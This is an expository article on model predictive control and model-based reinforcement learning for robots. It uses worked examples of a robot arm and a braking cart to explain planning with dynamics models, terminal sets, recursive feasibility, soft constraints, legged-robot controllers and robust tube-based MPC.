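# Simulating actions before taking them: model predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning

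## The common idea: predict, judge, then act

Model predictive control (MPC) and model-based reinforcement learning both control a machine with a model that predicts the results of the machine's actions. Engineers may write the model as equations, fit it to measurements, or train a neural network on recorded experience. The controller can then simulate an action before taking it and discard it if the predicted result is bad. Oil refineries have worked this way since the 1970s. Researchers now apply the idea to robot arms and vehicles, where a bad action can break something or hurt someone.

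The methods share a loop in which the controller observes its surroundings, simulates several candidate actions, judges the predicted outcomes, executes one candidate and observes again. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the industrial version. At each control interval, the algorithm computes a sequence of future adjustments, sends only the first one to the plant, and then repeats the calculation. Every model is somewhat wrong, but a new measurement at each round corrects the starting point, so the controller never acts for long on an outdated prediction.

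### An arm, a spoon and a glass

Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a spoon from behind a glass of water. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next: the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of the glass, and how full it is. An *observation* is the sensor data, here a camera image and the joint readings. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the two and treats it as a simplifying assumption that the observation reveals the state. This assumption often fails at a real table. The forearm may hide the glass from the camera halfway through the reach, and the controller then has to work from an estimate of where the glass was.

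An *action* is a command to the motors for one time step. A *dynamics model* is a function f that predicts the next state from the current state and an action:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

To simulate a sequence of actions, the controller feeds each predicted state back into f with the next action. The resulting simulated future is called a *rollout*, and its length is the *horizon*. With steps of a tenth of a second and a horizon of 20 steps, the arm's controller simulates two seconds ahead.

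The controller next judges the plans it has simulated. Suppose it has simulated three ways of reaching the spoon. The straight reach takes 1.0 second and knocks the glass. A curve to the left takes 1.4 seconds and misses the glass by 4 centimetres, and a path over the top takes 1.8 seconds and misses it by 9 centimetres. A *cost* is a number that the controller tries to make small. If the cost is the time in seconds plus a penalty of 0.3 for touching the glass, the straight reach wins with a cost of 1.3, because the penalty is smaller than the extra time needed to avoid the glass. A *constraint* is a condition that every accepted plan must satisfy, however low its cost. If the constraint is to stay at least 2 centimetres from the glass, the controller rejects the straight reach before comparing costs, and picks the curve to the left because it is the faster of the remaining two.

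A designer could also get the right answer by raising the penalty to 3, but this fails when some other saving is worth more than 3.

The arm then follows the curve for a tenth of a second, and its sensors measure the scene again. If a person has pushed the glass 5 centimetres to the left, into the arm's path, the controller rejects the curve in the next round of simulation and switches to the path over the top.

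Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a controller by trial and error, mostly uses *reward*, a number to make large. It is cost with the sign reversed. The field adds two more terms. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that maps a state directly to an action, a = π(s). A *value function* gives the total reward to expect from a given state onwards if a given policy does the acting:

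V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring and T is the last step of the task. Value functions are useful to a planner because a rollout has to stop somewhere. The controller can simulate two seconds and add the value of the final state as an estimate of all that comes later.

### Controllers that never compute an outcome

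A controller can also act without predicting or judging outcomes. A well-trained policy takes in an observation and outputs a good action. The most prominent robot controllers of recent years are of this type. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, place RT-2, the first VLA, and the later OpenVLA and π0 among the models that map observations directly to actions. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, write such a model as a function from past observations and an instruction to a chunk of future actions, with no future state in the formula. They call most VLAs "primarily reactive" and say this hurts performance in cases involving long tasks, delayed effects, hidden objects and contact,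 where a movement that looks plausible now can make a later step impossible.

At the table, a VLA steers round the glass because the people who recorded its training data steered round glasses. It may not do so when the scene changes. Kadam and Parsa report results on LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. OpenVLA and π0 both succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard set, but they fell to 0% when the testers moved objects slightly from their training positions. The newer π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. A planner with a bad model might have done no better. But unlike a direct policy, a planner produces a predicted outcome that an engineer can compare with a limit before the arm moves, even if the prediction is wrong.

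Direct policies may contain some foresight. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about planning that emerges in agents trained without an explicit world model (a dynamics model learned from data). A VLA may well carry something similar in its internal activations. But training can succeed without anyone deliberately building it in, and a safety test cannot easily use a prediction that engineers would first have to extract from the network.

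The two kinds of controller are also becoming harder to tell apart. World-action models predict future observations, usually video frames or compressed versions of them, together with the actions. Some of these models can run the loop above. Kadam and Parsa note that Cosmos Policy, which Nvidia built from a video generator, predicts both future states and their values and so can plan while the robot is running. Other world-action models learn to predict the future during training but then generate actions from the current observation alone. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) calls this "future-free inference", and *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) gives Fast-WAM and GigaWorld-Policy as examples of action-only inference. These models are no better equipped than direct policies to refuse a bad action. Even a model that does generate a future while the robot runs may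 generate just one, alongside the one action it was going to take anyway. That prediction can prevent a bad action only if something judges the predicted future and can reject the action.

### When the model runs, and what it can refuse

A team with a dynamics model must decide when to run it. Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish two options, decision-time planning and background planning. A third, used in robot safety, is to run the model to check actions that another controller proposes.

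**Planning at the moment of decision.** The controller simulates candidates while the robot is operating and picks one. MPC works this way, and Murphy's textbook classifies it as decision-time planning. At every control step, such a controller can reject any candidate it has simulated before sending a command to the motors, and it can choose a better one instead. It cannot choose the good path over the glass if that path was never a candidate, and a two-second simulation does not show water spilling two and a half seconds from now. Every candidate may fail the test, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot does in that case. All the computation has to fit between one command and the next.

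**Training a policy beforehand.** Here the policy practices inside the model before it is used. When the model predicts a collision with the glass, the policy receives a low reward, and the learning algorithm makes the action that caused the collision less likely. The policy can make thousands of these mistakes without knocking over a real glass. Once trained, it acts without looking ahead again. Sutton (1991), in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting*, wrote of his own system that "no planning intervenes between perception and action". This makes choosing an action faster, because one pass through the policy replaces a search over many rollouts. But if the policy meets an arrangement of glasses that the training did not cover, and proposes to swing through them, there is no simulated check to prevent it.

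Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared planning at decision time with planning in the background on tasks that call for fast responses. Decision-time planning did worse when both methods were in their classical forms. In their modern forms, it did as well or better, both when the agent was still learning its model and when it had to transfer to a changed task. The study measured performance, so it does not settle which kind of planning is safer. It does suggest that a designer who wants the agent to be able to refuse an action at run time need not give up much reward.

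**Checking what another controller proposes.** The model can also be used to check movements proposed by another controller, perhaps a VLA. A separate component, called a safety filter, simulates the consequences of a movement and either allows it or substitutes something known to be safe, such as braking. Like a planner, the filter rejects movements at run time, but its job is smaller because it only needs to recognise that a movement would end in broken glass, not work out how to fetch a spoon. This also means that when the filter brakes instead, the spoon stays where it was. For the large learned models, this use is still mostly a proposal. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports on a survey from Fudan University and two partner institutions, which suggests that world-action models *could* check planned movements against physical rules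 before execution. The survey also warns that a model which confidently predicts a wrong future can set off a long chain of actions that is hard to stop.

One robot can combine all three uses. A policy trained in simulation suggests a movement, a planner improves it, and a filter with a simpler, better-tested model determines the final movement. Kadam and Parsa mention other uses of world models, such as generating artificial training data and testing finished policies. Both count as preparation because they can keep a bad policy off the robot but cannot stop a particular bad movement.

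### From refineries and mazes to robots

The idea of repeated optimisation over a moving window is older than the computers that made it practical. Qin and Badgwell trace it to Propoi in 1963 and to a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus, who described measuring the state, rapidly computing a plan, using its first portion and starting over. The process industries tried it because the most profitable operating point of a refinery unit often lies where several limits meet. A controller earns money by holding the plant close to those limits without crossing them, and the standard control theory of the 1960s generally did not handle limits. Richalet and colleagues in France presented applications to a refinery column, a power-station steam generator and a PVC plant in 1976. According to Skogestad and Adams's *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (2025), Charles Cutler of Shell had sketched his version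 in a doctoral proposal in 1969 and wrote the program in 1973, when a strike locked him into a New Orleans refinery for three or four months. Skogestad and Adams insist that Cutler alone deserves the credit, whereas Qin and Badgwell credit Shell's engineers collectively. By the time of Qin and Badgwell's survey, vendors reported 4,542 installations, including 1,985 in refining, 13 in aerospace and defence and 7 in the car industry, according to the count reproduced in Rawlings's *MPC*.

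The second lineage comes from artificial intelligence. Around 1990 Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, proposed Dyna, a design in which an agent learns a model of its world while acting in it and uses the model to practise between real steps. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a test in a maze of 6 by 9 squares. An agent that learned only from real steps improved slowly. One that added 100 simulated steps for every real step had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Sutton also tested three Dyna systems in a maze where he blocked the familiar path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two of them found the detour, and the third collected almost no further reward.

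Predictive control had explicit constraints and made a fresh decision at every step, but it relied on models that suited a refinery. Cutler's model was a table of numbers recording how each output responds over time to a change in each input, and no such table covers a kitchen full of glasses, cloths and spoons seen through a camera. Reinforcement learning had ways to learn a model from experience, and later from images, but Dyna used its model to prepare a policy and then acted without looking ahead. A robot that plans with a learned model combines predictive control's decision loop with reinforcement learning's way of getting a model. PlaNet, which Lu and colleagues use as their representative example of model-based reinforcement learning, learned a compressed model of dynamics for this purpose. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it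 among the notable agents that plan at decision time, in a discussion that takes MPC as the representative method.

The obvious difficulty in the merger is computing time. In Qin and Badgwell's refinery hierarchy, the predictive controller runs once a minute, and simpler controllers below it act every second. In 2010, Cutler described a newer predictive controller for an ammonia plant with 41 adjustable inputs. It ran every ten seconds and needed less than half a second to compute. Robot controllers commonly run at around fifty cycles a second, according to The Decoder, while DreamZero, a world-action model that generates video of the future along with its actions, makes about seven predictions a second.

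## How model predictive control rules out an action

Model predictive control rules out an action when no acceptable plan begins with it. The designer settles what counts as acceptable by writing down an optimisation problem, and the controller solves that problem again at every control step. Grüne, in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, gives the standard form. With s for a state, a for an action and a horizon of n steps, the controller looks for the actions a₀ to aₙ₋₁ that

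minimise ℓ(s₀, a₀) + ℓ(s₁, a₁) + … + ℓ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + F(sₙ)

subject to these conditions:

- s₀ is the current state
- sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ) at every step, so that the plan obeys the dynamics model
- every sₖ lies in a set S of permitted states, and every aₖ in a set A of permitted actions
- the last state, sₙ, lies in a set Ω

The *stage cost* ℓ penalizes each step. A common choice, which Grüne uses in the lecture course *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2015), is the squared distance from the target plus a weighted square of the action, so that the machine approaches its target without wasting effort. The *terminal cost* F penalizes the state in which the plan ends, and so serves as a value function. S specifies the limits on the machine's position and speed, and A specifies the limits on what its motors and brakes can deliver. Ω is the *terminal set*, a set of states from which a known controller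 can keep the machine safe forever. Without Ω, a controller can accept every action in a sequence that leads to a crash.

### One control cycle

Take a cart that rolls towards a wall at 10 m/s. It can coast or brake, and the action a is its deceleration, anything from 0 to 5 m/s². The state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the dynamics model for the moving cart is

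dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − 0.1vₖ + 0.005aₖ

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − 0.1aₖ

and once the cart has stopped, the brake holds it in place. The only state constraint is d ≥ 0. The cart has a delivery to make at the wall, so the stage cost is d², which rewards getting there quickly. The horizon is 10 steps, or one second. For the moment there is no terminal set and no terminal cost, and the last state only has to satisfy d ≥ 0 like the others.

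Each cycle starts with an estimate of the state. A range sensor and a wheel sensor give noisy readings, and an estimator combines them into, say, d = 12 m and v = 10 m/s. The optimisation requires the whole state, and Grüne lists the resulting need for an estimator among the method's disadvantages. The controller then solves the problem from that state. Coasting for the full second would leave the cart 2 m from the wall, which satisfies the constraint, and no other plan gets closer, so coasting is optimal. The controller applies only the first action, coasting for a tenth of a second. It discards the other nine or keeps them as a starting guess for the next cycle, which begins at 11 m.

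### What the solver can promise

The cart's problem so far is a *quadratic program*: its cost has no terms more complex than squares and products of the unknowns, and its constraints, including the dynamics, are linear. Because the cost is also bowl-shaped, the problem is *convex*, so a solver cannot settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. The solver either finds the best plan or establishes that no acceptable plan exists, and the two results are equally valuable to a controller that must sometimes refuse actions.

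Nonlinear dynamics remove this certainty. An arm's equations of motion contain sines and cosines of its joint angles, so the acceptable plans no longer form a convex set. A solver may return a mediocre plan, or report failure even though a good plan exists. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control* (Bishop, Alvarez-Padilla et al., 2025) describes the usual method, sequential quadratic programming. It approximates the dynamics as linear around the current guess, solves the resulting quadratic program, updates the guess, and repeats.

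Robots often stop this process early and act on an unfinished optimisation. The controller in *Anti-Gravity Walking by a Flying Humanoid Robot* (2026), which plans joint torques and changes in thrust together, improves its latest solution by a single iteration before sending the next command. This works because the problem changes little from one cycle to the next.

Obstacles can make the set of allowed plans non-convex even when the dynamics are linear. For example, a robot arm can pass a glass on the left or on the right, but the average of those two plans goes through the glass.

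### The crash beyond the horizon

The cart coasts from 12 m to 8 m. At 8 m the controller still finds an acceptable plan that begins with coasting, because coasting for another tenth of a second and then braking fully for the remaining 0.9 seconds covers 7.975 m, just short of the wall. So the cart coasts to 7 m. From there, even one second of full braking covers 7.5 m, so for the first time the solver finds no acceptable plan. The cart brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s.

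The mistake happened well before the solver reported a problem. A cart that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s. Between 10 m and 7.5 m from the wall, a crash is unavoidable, but a one-second plan can still satisfy the constraints because the impact comes after the plan ends. The plan approved at 8 m breaks no constraint, even though it ends with the cart 2.5 cm from the wall and moving at 5.5 m/s.

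The repair is to restrict how a plan may end. The crudest version requires the cart to be standing still at the end of every plan. This is safe, but a cart with a one-second horizon could then never exceed 5 m/s, even with a kilometre of clear track ahead. A better terminal set contains every state from which the brakes can still stop the cart in time:

v² ≤ 10d

With this condition the controller at 12 m can no longer plan to coast for a whole second, since that plan ends 2 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and 100 is more than 20. The best remaining plan coasts for two steps and brakes fully for eight. It ends at 3.6 m and 6 m/s, where both sides of the condition equal 36. The controller coasts to 11 m, plans one step of coasting and nine of braking, coasts to 10 m, and brakes from there until the cart comes to rest at the wall. At 9 m and 10 m/s it would find no acceptable plan, and that would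 be the correct answer. The horizon is still only one second. (The new condition is curved, so the problem is no longer strictly a quadratic program, but it remains convex.)

### Why an acceptable plan today means one tomorrow

The cart's controller will never run into a state without an acceptable plan, provided that it starts with one. This property, *recursive feasibility*, follows from two conditions on the terminal set, which Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023), in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, list in their overview. There must be a terminal controller π_f, a rule that gives an action for every state in Ω, such that

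1. in every state of Ω, the state and the action π_f(s) satisfy all the constraints, and
2. the action leads to a state that is again in Ω.

For the cart, π_f is "brake fully". One step of full braking lowers both v² and 10d by v − 0.25, so if v² ≤ 10d held before the step, it holds afterwards.

Now suppose that the controller has found an acceptable plan a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, which leads through the states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and ends in Ω. It applies a₀. If the model is right, the machine is now in s₁. Consider the plan

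a₁, a₂, …, aₙ₋₁, π_f(sₙ)

which is the old plan without its first action and with one action of the terminal controller at the end. All but its last action lead through states that the controller has already checked. The last action is permitted by condition 1, and by condition 2 it leads to a state in Ω. The new plan is therefore acceptable. The solver may prefer a different one, but it cannot come up empty. The same argument applies at the next step, and at every step after that.

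The cart's run from 12 m shows this shift. The plan at 12 m is two steps of coasting, then eight of braking. One step later, the controller drops the coasting step it has taken and appends a braking step, which leaves one step of coasting and nine of braking. This is the same plan the controller found at 11 m.

The argument doesn't require the plans to be optimal. Köhler and colleagues point out that most of the guarantees still hold if the solver returns a merely acceptable plan, which helps a robot that has no time to finish its optimisation. But the argument assumes that the cart lands in s₁. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the cart arrives somewhere else, and the shifted plan may fail. The constraints must also stay the same, so the argument no longer applies if someone parks a second cart in front of the wall.

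### Reaching the target as well

Recursive feasibility keeps the machine within its limits for ever, but a cart that stops at the far end of the track and stays there satisfies every constraint too. To prove that the machine also reaches its target and stays there, which control theorists call *stability*, the designer needs the terminal cost. Besides the two conditions on Ω, it has to satisfy

F(f(s, π_f(s))) ≤ F(s) − ℓ(s, π_f(s))

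for every state s in Ω. In words, each step of the terminal controller must reduce the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step. F is then at least as large as everything the terminal controller would still have to pay on its way to the target.

The proof reuses the shifted plan. Let J*(s) be the cost of the best plan from s. Dropping the first action saves ℓ(s₀, a₀). Appending the terminal controller's action adds one stage cost and replaces the old terminal cost by the new one, and the condition on F ensures that these changes add up to zero or less. The shifted plan therefore costs at most J*(s₀) − ℓ(s₀, a₀), and the best plan from the new state cannot cost more than that:

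J*(s₁) ≤ J*(s₀) − ℓ(s₀, a₀)

So J* falls at every step by at least the stage cost just paid. It can never fall below zero, so all the stage costs that the machine ever pays add up to no more than J*(s₀). An endless series of non-negative costs with a finite sum has to shrink towards zero. If the stage cost is zero only at the target and grows with the distance from it, the machine must approach the target. (A full proof also has to show that a machine which starts near the target stays near it. J* serves for that as well.)

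The cart's terminal controller does not meet the new condition. Full braking stops the cart wherever it is, and if that is 3 m short of the wall, the stage cost stays at 9 forever while the terminal cost never falls. To give stability, a terminal controller has to steer the system to the target. Köhler and colleagues give the standard method, which goes back to Chen and Allgöwer in 1998. The designer approximates the dynamics near the target with linear equations and computes the best linear feedback rule for them, the linear-quadratic regulator. The same calculation yields a quadratic terminal cost. The terminal set is the region where this cost is below a threshold, which the designer makes small enough for the constraints to hold and for the approximation error not to matter.

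The region of states from which the controller has an acceptable plan can be very small. A cart 50 m from its parking place and moving at 10 m/s is in no danger, but the controller has no acceptable plan because no one-second plan can take the cart to the neighbourhood of the parking place. A target that moves while the machine is running can cause the same failure. Köhler and colleagues let the optimisation also choose an artificial target that the machine can reach within the horizon, and penalise the distance between the artificial target and the real one.

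### A long horizon instead

Designers can also drop Ω and F if they make the horizon long enough. The cart needs two seconds, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, to stop from 10 m/s, so the horizon needs 21 steps to cover one coasting step and a full stop. With only 20 steps, a plan that starts 10.98 m from the wall can coast once and brake 19 times without touching it. The cart would still crash, because after coasting it is 9.98 m from the wall and needs 10 m to stop.

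In *NMPC without terminal constraints*, Grüne proves the general rule. Lengthening the horizon can only shrink the set of states that have an acceptable plan. If this set stops shrinking at some horizon, every longer horizon gives recursive feasibility. His example, which is similar to the cart, is a point moving on a line. Its position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1, its acceleration is limited to some value ū, and each step lasts one time unit. Weaker brakes require a longer horizon, because the set stops shrinking at 1/ū + 1 steps, rounded up. This is 2 steps when ū = 1 and 11 when ū = 0.1.

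Stability needs a long horizon too. Suppose that the best plan from any state, over any horizon, costs at most γ times the smallest stage cost possible in that state. Grüne shows that the machine then approaches its target if

n > 2 + ln(γ − 1) / (ln γ − ln(γ − 1))

This gives 3 steps for γ = 2, 9 for γ = 5, 23 for γ = 10 and 60 for γ = 20. The bound is the best this assumption allows, since for any shorter horizon some system with the same γ fails to settle. But Grüne concedes that γ is hard to compute for a real machine, so in practice a designer tends to lengthen the horizon until the simulations look right. Simulations are weaker evidence than a proof, and every added step enlarges the problem that must be solved in each cycle.

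In return, the designer does not have to construct a terminal set, which may be the harder job for a complicated task. Grüne's survey includes a simulation of 64 points that move through a field of three round obstacles without hitting them or one another. The controller predicts only six steps of 0.02 seconds ahead and has no terminal set. With a terminal set, either the set would have had to include the space around the obstacles or the horizon would have had to be far longer. The points move at no more than 1 unit per second and can brake at 12 units per second squared, so they can stop in less than a tenth of a second, which is within the 0.12-second horizon. Grüne conjectures that six steps suffice for recursive feasibility here, but he did not check this rigorously.

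### Hard limits, soft limits and no plan at all

All the constraints so far have been *hard*, meaning that every accepted plan must satisfy them. To make a constraint *soft*, the designer adds an unknown e ≥ 0 for the size of the violation and includes in the cost function a penalty that grows with e. For example, if the cart should normally stay half a metre from the wall, the hard constraint is d ≥ 0.5 and the soft one is d ≥ 0.5 − e.

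The form of the penalty affects whether the controller violates a constraint that it could satisfy. Suppose each metre of encroachment, e, lowers the rest of the objective by 2. A penalty of 3e keeps e at zero, because each metre adds more to the objective than it removes. A penalty of 3e² produces an encroachment of a third of a metre, because the penalty on the first few centimetres is very small. Raising the weight from 3 to 30 reduces the encroachment to about 3 cm, but no finite weight reduces it to zero. A linear penalty that is steep enough therefore acts as a hard constraint whenever some plan can satisfy that constraint, and allows a violation only when none can.

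Limits on the actions should remain hard constraints. If they only carried a penalty, a plan could rely on braking at 7 m/s² when the brakes can deliver only 5, and the car would not stop as predicted.

If every state constraint is soft, the solver always returns a plan. Suppose the cart has reached 7 m at 10 m/s, and even the wall is a soft constraint with a very high penalty. The controller then returns a plan of full braking that ends half a metre inside the wall. The plan is useful because full braking is the right action at that point, but it does not prevent the collision. Engineers can at least monitor e. A few centimetres of encroachment on a comfort margin are routine, but any violation at the wall should set off an alarm.

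A controller with hard constraints needs another way to choose an action when the solver returns no plan. If the last accepted plan ended in a terminal set, the machine can carry out the rest of that plan and then switch to the terminal controller, which for the cart means braking. This works when the solver crashes or runs out of time, but not when the wall turns out to be closer than the sensors indicated, because the controller checked the old plan against the old distance. The last resort is a fixed action such as an emergency stop. A cart can stop safely this way, but a two-legged robot in the middle of a stride would fall over.

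### Walking machines

Di Carlo, Wensing and colleagues used a quadratic program to make a 45 kg four-legged robot trot, bound and gallop in *Dynamic Locomotion in the MIT Cheetah 3 Through Convex Model-Predictive Control* (2018). The state is the position, orientation and velocity of the trunk, and the actions are the forces the feet exert on the ground. The horizon is one gait cycle, which lasts a third to half a second. A fixed timetable determines which feet are on the ground at each moment, and a simple formula determines where they land.

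To keep the problem convex, Di Carlo and colleagues greatly simplified the robot, modeling it as a single rigid block with massless legs. The legs make up only about a tenth of this robot's mass, so the error is small. The model also assumes that the trunk stays nearly level and ignores a gyroscopic term that matters only in fast rotation. It computes the effect of future forces as if the robot were following its intended path, which is wrong as soon as someone shoves it. Replanning limits this error, because the controller makes a new plan from the measured state within 40 milliseconds of a disturbance. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that an accurate model of the present instant matters more than an accurate model of the whole horizon.

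The robot galloped at up to 3 m/s. When someone kicked it hard enough to push its body sideways at over 1 m/s, it recovered and stayed within 10 degrees of level. It also climbed a staircase littered with bits of wood without using cameras.

The controller's hard constraints apply only to the forces at the feet. Each foot on the ground must push down with between 10 and 666 newtons, and the sideways force in each direction may be at most 0.6 times the downward force, so that the foot does not slip. The controller penalizes tilting the trunk but does not forbid it, and no terminal set restricts the state in which a plan must end. Some plan therefore always satisfies the constraints, and a plan in which the robot falls over can satisfy them too, although it is heavily penalized. Some problems also came from what the model left out. It does not include the legs, which could not swing forward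 fast enough above 3 m/s. On one descent of the stairs, the robot kicked its own power switch and shut itself off.

Newer controllers often predict the motion of the whole body. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that modeling every joint lets the controller account directly for joint limits, limb inertia, what the feet can reach, and collisions of the robot with itself. Such models are nonlinear, and the flying humanoid's controller deals with this by running a single iteration per command. Bishop and colleagues instead kept all the joints of a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, but replaced the nonlinear equations with one linear approximation, computed around a standing pose and never updated.

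This was enough for ordinary walking. The Go2 recovered from moderate pushes. Its reference motion was only stepping in place, but the robot chose its own footsteps back to the goal from ten starting positions, up to 1.7 m away and turned by as much as 90 degrees. It also stepped onto a 24 cm box, with some joints 60 degrees away from the pose for which the approximation is exact.

Bishop and colleagues then used the same method to control the lower body of Nadia, a hydraulic humanoid. Each of Nadia's legs accounts for about 23% of its mass, so a model with massless legs, like the Cheetah's, would have ignored almost half the robot's mass. The model they used also simplified Nadia's knee, a four-bar linkage, to a hinge. Nadia walked forward at 0.17 m/s and did not fall in any of the six eight-step trials with its longest stride, although the controller had trouble keeping the feet flat. These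 were slow walks on level ground, and Bishop and colleagues claim only that one linear model suffices when joint angles and body tilt stay moderate.

The linear model's horizon is 0.2 seconds, a third of the time one of Nadia's feet spends in the air during the faster walk. The problem has a terminal cost but no terminal set, so nothing guarantees that the next cycle will have an acceptable plan. Unlike the Cheetah's controller, this one has hard constraints on the robot's motion as well as on its forces. A foot timetabled to be on the ground must be at ground level and must not slide. When someone pushed the Go2 too hard or for too long, no plan could satisfy these constraints, and the controller failed. Bishop and colleagues suggest adding a planner that revises the footfall timetable so that the robot can put a foot down early to catch itself.

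## Allowing for a wrong model: safety margins in predictive control

Recursive feasibility holds for the model, which may not match the cart. Suppose worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², but the model still uses 5. Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 12.5 m instead of 10. The cart coasts to 10 m from the wall, as before, and brakes fully. After one step the model predicts a speed of 9.5 m/s, but the cart is moving at 9.6, and from there the solver finds no acceptable plan. The cart hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Any plan that starts braking between 12.5 m and 10 m from the wall satisfies every constraint in the model but also ends in a crash.

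An engineer who knows how worn the brakes are can set the model's braking deceleration to 4 m/s². More often, engineers know only that the model's error stays within some limit. Robust MPC uses that limit to calculate how far a plan must stay from danger.

### How errors add up

Robust MPC plans with the model

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ) + wₖ

where the *disturbance* wₖ is everything the model gets wrong in that step, such as friction, wind or a mistaken weight. The designer does not try to predict wₖ, and only specifies a *disturbance set* W that it is supposed never to leave. To cover the worn brakes, W would have to include an extra 0.1 m/s of speed and an extra half centimetre of travel per step. The controller accepts a plan only if it satisfies the constraints for every sequence of disturbances in W.

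A one-number system shows how quickly small errors add up:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1

Here x might be how far a balancing robot leans, x⁺ is the lean one step later, and u is the action. If the robot does nothing, the lean grows by a fifth at every step. Both x and u have to stay between −1 and 1. The planner ignores w and computes planned states z and planned actions v from z⁺ = 1.2z + v. If the robot carries out the planned actions unchanged, the error e = x − z follows e⁺ = 1.2e + w, and after k steps it can be as large as

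0.1 × (1 + 1.2 + … + 1.2ᵏ⁻¹) = 0.5 × (1.2ᵏ − 1)

| Steps ahead | Largest error without feedback | Largest error with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.364 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 2.596 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 18.669 | 0.200 |

To keep x within 1 whatever happens, the planner must reduce the limit on z by the largest possible error, which is called *constraint tightening*. Without feedback, the tightened limit is 0.636 at the third step and 0.007 at the sixth. At the seventh, no value of z satisfies it, so a ten-step problem has no acceptable plan even for a robot that starts perfectly upright.

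### A tube held together by feedback

That calculation is far too pessimistic, because it assumes that the robot will follow ten planned actions blindly. In reality it will measure its lean at every step and correct it. The planner can take this into account by planning a rule for the corrections along with the actions:

u = v − 0.7(x − z)

The error now follows e⁺ = (1.2 − 0.7)e + w = 0.5e + w. Each step halves the existing error and adds a disturbance of at most 0.1, so the total never exceeds 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2. The states within 0.2 of the planned path form a *tube*, and the robot stays inside it for every disturbance in W.

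The corrections can be as large as 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the planner has to hold that much of the available action in reserve. It works with |z| ≤ 0.8 and |v| ≤ 0.86 instead of the original limits of 1. The cart in the opening example had no reserve because its plan already used the full 5 m/s², so when the speed came out too high, it could not brake harder. If worn brakes deliver only four fifths of the commanded deceleration, a planner limited to 4 m/s² leaves room to raise the command to 5 and get the planned 4.

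The tube also restores recursive feasibility. After one step the robot is within 0.2 of the planned state z₁, though probably not exactly at it, so the controller can start its next plan from z₁. The planned states follow their own equation exactly, so the shifted-plan argument applies to them if the terminal controller respects the tightened limits. The robot remains within 0.2 of these planned states.

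Mayne, Raković and Seron (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, developed this method with a tube of constant width. Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues (2021), in *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC*, call it one of the two most widely used versions. The other version starts every plan at the measured state and uses margins that grow along the horizon. For the balancing robot, these are 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies growing margins to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum with a disturbance of at most 0.075 volts on the input. Each margin is 0.815 times the previous one plus the first step's margin, so the margins level off at about 5.4 times the first step's margin.

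In both versions the designer fixes the feedback rule in advance. Sieber and colleagues instead optimise the planned path and the tube together, so the controller can choose a different response to disturbances for each plan.

All this assumes that the controller has the exact state x. If the robot's lean sensor can be wrong by 0.05, the error the controller corrects can be off by the same amount. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) handles this by jointly bounding two errors, the gap between the true and estimated states and the gap between the estimated and planned states, and tightening the constraints to allow for both.

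### What the margins cost

Computing time is the smaller drawback. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) shows that, for linear systems, the robust problem is still a quadratic program and only slightly more complex than the ordinary one.

The larger drawback is that the margins restrict what the machine may do. Raković and Mayne's example is a system with two state variables, similar to a position and a speed, and disturbances of up to 0.5 in each. They optimised the feedback to keep the margins small. Even so, we can infer from their published numbers that the limit on the first variable drops from 1.85 to about 0.93, the limit on the second from 2 to 1, and the largest planned action from 2.4 to about 1.5.

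For the balancing robot, the tube is twice as wide as the bound on w. If the designer raises that bound from 0.1 to 0.5 as a precaution, the margin becomes 1, and the only plan left is to stand upright and never move. An arm with a 3 cm tube that must stay 2 cm from every glass needs 5 cm of clearance on each side, so its controller may rule out reaching for a spoon that the arm could easily have reached. Margins also shrink the set of states from which the controller has an acceptable plan. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) therefore searches for the feedback that needs the least constraint tightening.

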